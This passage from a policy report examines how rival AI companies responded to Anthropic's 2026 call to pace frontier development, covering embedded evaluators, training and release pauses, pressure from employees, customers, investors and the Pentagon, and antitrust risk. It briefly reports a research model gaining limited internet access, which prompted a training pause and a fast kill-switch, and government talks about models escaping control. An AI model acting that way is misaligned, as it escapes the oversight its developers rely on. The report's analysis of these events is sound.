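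| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, on site, with internal tools | Ongoing, announced 15 October 2026 | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
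| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

Anthropic and OpenAI have much the same redaction rights, but they differ on how long evaluators stay, whom evaluators can talk to and whether evaluators can write about models the public hasn't seen.

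The spring pilot produced fewer redactions than METR's later work at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the two exercises addressed different questions, but the pattern is unsurprising, since the closer evaluators get to how a company builds its models, the more of what they see is secret. Evaluators with employee-like access may therefore learn far more than they would on a brief visit but be able to tell the public only a little more.

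This pilot is the clearest evidence of outside access at Google and Meta, and it took place six months before Amodei's essay. Both companies could evidently give evaluators access to their internal models, so a refusal to go further would be a choice and not a technical problem. SpaceX's xAI did not take part, and Musk's three-word agreement in September included no promise about access.

### Whether anyone slowed down

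OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported that the company announced on 18 August, 25 days before Amodei's essay, a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

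OpenAI lost time to these pauses and didn't wait for rivals before taking them. But the first came before Amodei published his essay, so it can't have been a response to it, and OpenAI gave a specific security failure as the reason for the second. The pauses are closer to a factory stopping its line after an accident than to pacing, which would mean developing AI at a consistently slower rate.

Anthropic took its clearest step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. In a second essay, published that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also slow progress in general and set speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete. Anthropic had taken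 what Amodei called "first steps" towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Amodei still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

In the second essay, Amodei also returns to the race to the top, which he attributes partly to recruits who turn down rivals and tell them which of Anthropic's safety practices were the reason. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

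Pausing releases would cost Anthropic revenue, and anyone could see whether it was keeping to the pause. But the pause may do little to slow AI progress. If METR is right that AI itself causes most of Anthropic's speed-up, progress depends mainly on how Anthropic uses its best models internally, which a release pause doesn't restrict. A pause could even free some computing power for research. Rivals would also take longer to find out how far ahead Anthropic was, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of delay makes a voluntary pace collapse.

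Google's releases show no sign of slowing. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay on 12 September, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Companies take months to develop a model, so Google must have started these before the essay appeared. If it has slowed its research since September, outsiders will not see the effect until 2027.

METR's estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's plea, either. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts the doubled pace with that plea, but METR measured roughly a year of progress, and only the last seven weeks of its assessment came after the plea. The estimate does support Amodei's claim that AI had sped up.

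To judge that, outsiders would need the same measurement again in a year and comparable figures from the other companies. OpenAI has published data on its models' perplexity over time, which may help. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steady fall shows steady improvement. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

### Capture, authority and independence

David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered the chief executives late on the same Saturday. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a stunt for the midterm elections. Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Berkowitz reported that Sacks also highlighted the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

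Sacks's test is a poor one because it can't distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. In the example of companies A and B, a company that restrains itself alone earns less and its rival earns more, so even a sincere company would refuse to slow down alone. Anyone who believes that slowing down helps China should also be glad if both companies fail the test.

Still, Sacks was right to ask for action instead of words, and the actions since then have been mixed. Anthropic let evaluators in and held back new models, though no law required it to. It also stopped the check that would have shown how it divides its computing power. Joint action carries legal risks, as Amodei acknowledged. Within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

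Another objection is that Amodei has no right to set the pace for anyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public while telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion.

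The models partly support this objection. If every company moves at the same pace, their relative positions stay the same, which suits the leader and gives a rival in third place more reason to resist. Amodei responds that governments should write the rules, and the second essay is mostly a proposal for legislation. That addresses Karpf's point about authority, at least in principle. Until such a law exists, though, Anthropic decides what its evaluators can see, what they must leave out and which checks they can finish.

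*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

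Two months later there was some evidence on each point. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it published its estimate in the month Anthropic was planning what might be the largest share sale in history. It also criticised the redactions and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. An organisation controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to have done all this. On the other hand, two and a half full-time staff were examining a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars, Anthropic cancelled part of their work, and METR itself noted that it might lose access in future for criticising redactions.

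Both kinds of evaluator depend on Anthropic, METR for access and Accenture for fees. Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees but leave the company in control of access. Only a law or a binding contract, like the one unions used under the Accord in Bangladesh, would stop a company from sending away evaluators it had come to dislike.

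Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter along with access, according to EconoTimes. So far each agreement has its own scope and method, which makes companies hard to compare.

### How much was Amodei's doing

There is a strong case that shared pressures led both Altman and Amodei to support pacing. OpenAI helped to word the July petition, and 45 days before Amodei's essay, Altman told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. On 11 September, the day before the essay appeared, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. All the companies faced pressure from the July attack, the speed of AI progress and the approaching elections. Altman would probably have supported slowing down in September even without Amodei's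 essay.

Musk's case is harder to explain that way. He had been under the same pressures all summer without making a public endorsement, then made one within an hour of the essay, so the essay probably explains the timing. But a three-word endorsement is easy to give, so it is weak evidence of whether Musk would ever hold xAI back.

Amodei's influence is easiest to see in the promise of evaluators. The petition doesn't mention them, and neither did Altman's reported remarks in July. Altman's promise used the essay's phrase, "employee-like access", on the day the essay came out. A shared cause can explain why both companies want more outside checking, but not why they described it in the same words within hours. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy similarly gave rivals a text to copy when they had other reasons to write one.

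Outside evaluation predated Amodei's essay. METR had been inside four companies in the spring, and OpenAI had worked with both METR and Apollo before. Without the essay, OpenAI would probably have kept bringing in outside testers for particular projects, but it would have had less reason to call them embedded, and critics would have had no promise to judge the result against. The accord may have done as much as the essay to turn Altman's words into signed agreements, since OpenAI cited the accord and not the essay when it announced them.

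Rivals followed Anthropic furthest on the one thing it had committed to do. They offered little more than agreement on the pace of progress, where Anthropic made no commitment of its own in September, much as the models predict.

OpenAI's next agreement with Transluce should help show which explanation is better. The two plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, although they haven't settled the details. By then the July attack will be half a year old and the elections will be over. If those pressures led OpenAI to let assessors in, the new terms should be no more generous than the old ones. If OpenAI is trying to match Anthropic, its assessors should get access closer to what METR has.

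## Who applies the pressure: employees, customers, investors and governments

In the example of companies A and B, B matched A's restraint only if it would face a large enough penalty for continuing to race alone. For an AI company, that penalty could come from its employees, customers and investors, or from the governments that regulate it or buy from it. The evidence on the first three groups is mostly testimony, polls and small experiments. The evidence on governments is better, but they have punished restraint as well as encouraged it.

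### Recruits who explain why they said no

When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Rivals would have good reason to match a commitment if they were losing researchers because they hadn't made it. Suppose the promised practice costs $20 million a year and replacing a lost researcher costs $5 million. A company that loses more than four researchers a year because it lacks the practice would save money by adopting it.

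Amodei has a stake in this story, though, because it makes Anthropic's success look good for the whole industry. The essay doesn't name the practices or the rivals, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. If only half of the candidates who cite it mean it, the rival in the example should wait until more than eight have cited it.

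The record only partly supports Amodei's claim that a public commitment influences rivals most when the leading company makes it. OpenAI had the best model in 2023, when rivals began copying Anthropic's safety policy. If a company can influence its rivals without leading, it is harder to justify speeding up the field in order to influence them. Amodei replies that a company has less influence when it is behind, but he gives no evidence of how much less.

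Experiments suggest that workers value responsible employers. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), the management scholar Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told a randomly chosen group about the employer's social responsibility. Those people were willing to work for less. In *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), Burbano told workers where their employer stood on a divisive political question. Those who disagreed became less motivated, but those who agreed did not become significantly more motivated.

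The later experiment suggests that an AI company calling for slower progress could discourage some of its engineers without inspiring anyone else. Many joined to build the most capable models, though few would object to outside testing. However, Burbano's workers did brief jobs for small sums, so the experiments can't show how large either effect would be among people who earn millions.

AI researchers' moves between companies are more relevant but harder to interpret. Amodei said in 2025 that many Anthropic employees were turning down $100 million offers from Meta, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic kept its staff better than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The investment firm SignalFire estimated that year that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. At least one prominent researcher, Jan Leike, gave safety as a reason for making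 that move in 2024. He accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to a separate Fortune article (2025).

But staying at Anthropic also paid well. The company was worth $61.5 billion when Meta made its offers and has since reached $965 billion. If it had issued no new shares, a stake worth $10 million then would now be worth about $157 million. Nobody could have counted on that in 2025, but employees who expected Anthropic to grow quickly had a financial reason to stay, whatever they thought about safety. Rivals can also slow departures without changing their safety practices. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they leave.

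### Google's employees in 2018 and 2026

Employees can also pressure their own company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI weapons designed mainly to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics.

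Google's main competitors didn't follow. Amazon and Microsoft said that year that they would keep working with the military, and Palantir took over much of Maven. Google formally kept its promise for more than six years, then deleted it on 4 February 2025, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recorded. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the deletion came weeks after Trump took office.

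On 27 April 2026 more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking the company to refuse classified military work. Within hours, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, and Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

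*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several explanations from current and former employees for their weaker position. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and AI might replace some of them. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which people could have used to organise. Too much else changed between 2018 and 2026 to say which of these mattered most, but the comparison shows that a protest that worked once may fail at the same company eight years later.

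### Customers and the public

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. The margin is wider for each party's supporters because there are fewer of them in the sample. If about 800 of those interviewed were Republicans, their margin would be nearly 5 points, so it is likely but not certain that most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly.

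Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. On this question, the public is closer to Amodei than to Trump, who opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. But voters who want slower AI have no obvious party to support. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

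AP-NORC didn't ask whether people would change their chatbot over any of this. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), the economists Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested what shoppers actually do. They put Fair Trade labels on two coffees in 26 American supermarkets, and sales of the labelled coffees rose by almost 10%. When they also raised the prices by 8% or 9%, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30%.

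An AI company that lets in outside evaluators might gain some customers, because its product is just as good and it has a public commitment to point to. A company that slows down will eventually have a worse product than its rivals. Businesses that use AI to write software can measure the difference, and they may switch to a rival rather than accept a worse product for the sake of the commitment.

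The clearest case of customers punishing an AI company came in February 2026. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use, then signed a Pentagon contract just after the government blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on them. Nolan reported that some customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI staff protested and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and by 2 March OpenAI had added stronger language on surveillance.

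Customers and employees acted at the same time, so we can't tell which of them persuaded Altman. Nolan gives no figures for how many customers left. Google's deal two months later attracted less criticism, although the legal experts Nolan spoke to thought its terms were looser. Similarly, when banks left their climate alliance, later departures drew less attention than the first.

### Investors

The evidence is weakest for investors. Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). It also risked a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its value still rose almost sixteenfold between the summer of 2025 and late 2026. Investors evidently tolerated these costs, but they may have been paying for the best models rather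 than the principles. No similar company without such commitments is available for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's value would have risen more or less without them.

Selling shares to the public could make a company more cautious or less. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements, so a company has to be more careful about what it claims. In November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But shareholders also expect growth, and a company that has told them about a $30 trillion market will find it awkward to explain why it is holding back its best product. Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do, suggests that he expected public shareholders to make that work harder.

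Investors also have less power over some of the rivals. Cao and colleagues found that companies improved after shareholders at a competitor narrowly passed a proposal on social responsibility. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of the votes at Google's parent company, so other shareholders can't pass a proposal the founders oppose.

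### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to documents that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that condition.

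Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

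The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March. No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

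Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a supply chain risk and got opposite results. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside one version of the designation, and Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the court found a violation of free speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version, 2–1, under a broader law from 2018. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

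On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force then.

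### What the rivals did

The rivals took the work, and the table compares their terms with the ones Anthropic wanted. OpenAI published extracts from its contract, while the other companies' terms come from press reports.

| Company | Date | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused on 26 February 2026 | Prohibited | Prohibited if fully autonomous |
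| xAI | February 2026 | No apparent restriction | No apparent restriction |
| OpenAI | Late February, amended by 2 March | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | AI may not direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control |
| Google | April 2026 | "Not intended" for it, with no enforceable ban | "Not intended" for it without appropriate human oversight, with no enforceable ban |

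OpenAI came closest to following Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters, told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked it to offer other companies the same terms. The amendment also covers the purchased records that Amodei had warned about. Anthropic's refusal seems to have set the standard by which people judged OpenAI's agreement, as happened with the garment companies' rival scheme after Rana Plaza.

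But the resemblance may be superficial. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on weapons applies only where existing rules already require human control, while Anthropic's ban would have applied whatever the rules required. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof of those claims. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

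Google conceded more. Its terms require it to adjust its safety filters if the government asks, according to a legal researcher Nolan interviewed. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the department had given Congress almost no details of these contracts, and asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic.

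Hegseth's January order influenced all the companies, and xAI reached its agreement before Anthropic had refused. But each agreement made the next one easier to defend. Google described itself as part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Pentagon officials reportedly hoped that the May agreements would push Anthropic to give in too.

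The Pentagon's demand and the Brazilian state law that broke up the soy pact both penalised companies for going further than the law required. The appeals court's ruling could extend that penalty to other AI developers, because they all shape their models' behaviour through training. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

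The ruling leaves companies free to argue for slower AI. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight. That isolation might have discouraged rivals from siding with it, but Altman and Musk, whose companies both held Pentagon contracts, publicly agreed with Amodei in September.

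### When governments reward caution

Governments can also give companies a reason to follow a cautious leader. Companies may want to forestall a law, or they may expect one and prepare for it. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* argues that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rival companies' safety frameworks became similar, even without a race to the top. This explanation fits the companies that published their frameworks just before the Paris summit better than it fits OpenAI, which published its own much earlier.

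Federal contracts can also reward caution. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI companies were offering the White House safety measures to keep their contracts. Six months earlier, the same government had blacklisted Anthropic over safeguards that restricted what the military could do. The August measures instead addressed models that escape control, which the military also wants to prevent. The government might therefore come to require embedded evaluators in its contracts even while it opposes Anthropic's limits and a slowdown.

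### Which companies feel the pressure

Of these pressures, only law affects a company regardless of what its executives and customers think. California, for example, requires xAI as well as Anthropic to publish a safety framework. Federal contracts influence most of the big American developers but not Chinese ones, and they currently favor the company that sets the fewest limits on military use.

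Recruits put the most pressure on companies that want to hire people who care about safety. In principle they could influence every frontier company, because all of them compete for the same small group of researchers, but a rival can look for people who don't care about safety or try to outbid Anthropic for those who do. Investors have little power over companies whose founders control the votes, and there is no good evidence that investors have pushed any AI company towards restraint.

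The public gets angriest at companies that have made promises. OpenAI had endorsed Anthropic's limits, so critics could accuse it of hypocrisy within days of its deal. Google had deleted its weapons pledge more than a year before it signed, so signing did not break a promise.

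## Competition law: when following a rival becomes an unlawful agreement

The bakery, the butcher and the greengrocer might have broken American competition law if they had met and agreed to close on Sundays. In 1973, car dealers around Detroit agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some weekday evenings, partly because their sales staff wanted shorter hours. The FTC ruled in 1989 that the dealers had unlawfully restrained competition, since opening hours are part of what a shop offers its customers, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling. The FTC would have had no case if each dealer had seen its neighbours close and independently decided to do the same.

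### Copying is legal, agreeing may not be

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement, so it doesn't break Section 1. Neither does a rival that sees this and decides on its own to do the same. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled for film distributors that had each refused to supply new films to a suburban Baltimore cinema, because acting alike did not prove that they had agreed. A rule against copying would also be hard to obey, since a company can't forget what its competitors are doing.

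If companies do agree, judges usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't argue that their reasons were good. Agreements between competitors to limit output are the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development this way.

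Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification for an agreement between rivals. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the companies' business.

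The closest precedent for slowing a technology isn't encouraging. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. An AI slowdown would have a better purpose, but it would also be an agreement between competitors not to outdo one another in research.

### How courts infer an agreement

Companies seldom write down an illegal agreement, so courts accept indirect evidence, such as private contacts between rivals or a decision that would make no sense for a company acting alone. In the example of companies A and B, B earned 9 by racing while A held back, and 6 by holding back too. If both hold back, a judge may suspect a deal because B gave up 3. But if customers would punish B enough for racing alone, B has its own reason to hold back. Anthropic argues for coordination on the grounds that a company that slows down alone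 achieves little and falls behind. That argument makes a joint slowdown look more like a conspiracy, because it implies that neither company would have slowed down alone.

Rivals can also accept an invitation by acting on it, without replying. In 1934 a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew what the others had been asked. The distributors did as the letter asked, and the Supreme Court held in 1939 that this was enough to show an agreement.

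A public announcement can also be an invitation to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors that the company would stop fighting its only national rival for customers and raise prices if the rival did likewise, but would otherwise resume the price war. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting collusion, without alleging that the rival had accepted, and the company settled in 2006. The FTC can bring such a case under the FTC Act without proving the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires.

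A company that publicly says its move depends on a rival's isn't always liable. In October 2008 the head of the airline AirTran told analysts that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, didn't charge. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and a federal court ruled for the airlines in 2017, but only after eight years of litigation. Delta had its own reason to charge, because it had just merged with Northwest, which already had the fee.

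### One slowdown, three routes

Suppose six AI companies each release a major model every three months, and from January they all switch to every six months. Customers then get 12 new models a year instead of 24. That effect is the same however the companies arrived at the change, but whether the change is legal depends heavily on how they did so.

In the first version, A announces that it will spend three more months testing each model, whatever its rivals do. The others watch, and each decides separately that it can bear the same delay or that its customers now expect the extra testing. This is lawful even if all of them are copying A.

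In the second version, A promises to switch if the other five do. The others each announce the same condition, and once the sixth company has done so, everyone's condition is met. The companies haven't met or signed anything, but a court could well find an agreement, because each accepted an offer they could all read. The FTC might even object to A's first announcement, as it did with Valassis, although it would have to argue that a promise about testing resembles one about prices. Anthropic came close to making such an offer in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

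In the third version, the six companies sign a pact with a start date, inspections and penalties. They would clearly have agreed, and a court might condemn the pact without considering why they signed it. Felstead observes that the features that make companies keep to a pause, such as commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best proof of an agreement. A conditional commitment that protects a company from being exploited can therefore expose it to legal risk.

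Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which, when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every company developing a similar model pauses. Felstead thinks the scheme would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor than if the companies made a pact between them. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

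### The case against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their only claim is that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their models more slowly (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

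*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint also cites the July petition, Altman's remark on 14 September that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and regular meetings of company representatives since July. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

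The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing on restraint, which the complaint calls a "shortcut" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't allege that the dangers are invented, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

By 3 October the companies had received the complaint but hadn't answered it. They had until mid-October to do so, and the first case conference is on 23 December. The obvious defence is that four executives separately said they liked an idea. That would work best for SpaceX, since Musk's three words are most of the evidence against it. The other three companies have to explain their meetings, but their public statements don't mention a speed, date or penalty. Altman clearly accepted the promise to admit evaluators, which he called a "great idea", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement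 on safety* (2026). A court could find that the companies agreed on evaluators but not on speed.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Suppose that 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that for a year they got 5% less value than they should have. Each has lost $12, for a total of $120 million. The law triples this to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

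The complaint concedes that no effect on products has appeared yet. Google's four releases in seven weeks would help the defence, as would METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though this evidence is also awkward for executives who said they wanted to slow down.

### Asking for permission

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In the essay, he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

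The complaint cites Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew coordination was risky, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. Neither inference is strong. A careful company asks about the law even when its plans are legal, and Altman may have meant steps OpenAI can take alone, such as admitting evaluators.

Officials in Washington have been unsympathetic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

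The companies may also have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption could let them agree on how fast to compete, which goes further than a waiver for conversations in which they compare dangers.

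Sharing information about threats is less contentious. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill with a narrow exemption for it, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed.

In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into the subject. An article in Lawfare had proposed in March that new guidance should commit the agencies to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

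The companies may not need an exemption for everything they want to do together. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles are already enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

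But neither existing principles nor new guidance would prevent subscribers or state governments from suing the companies. A law that required companies to stop at a certain level of danger would protect them better, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

### Climate alliances and soy

American critics of the climate alliances argued that financial companies were in effect organising a boycott of fossil fuels. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. In March 2023, the German reinsurer Munich Re left a similar alliance for insurers, citing "material antitrust risks", and said it would pursue its climate goals alone. AXA and Allianz left in May, after 23 attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members.

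Members of the banking alliance set their own targets, which made a boycott hard to prove. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance nine days later. In August 2025 a judge allowed most of the states' claims to proceed.

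In August 2025, investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition regulator, opened a case against about 30 soy companies and ordered them to suspend the Soy Moratorium. CADE's tribunal later postponed the suspension to January 2026. The investigators objected that competing traders were jointly setting the terms on which they would buy soy, and sharing commercially sensitive information to do so. The major traders had left the moratorium by the time the Supreme Court found it constitutional.

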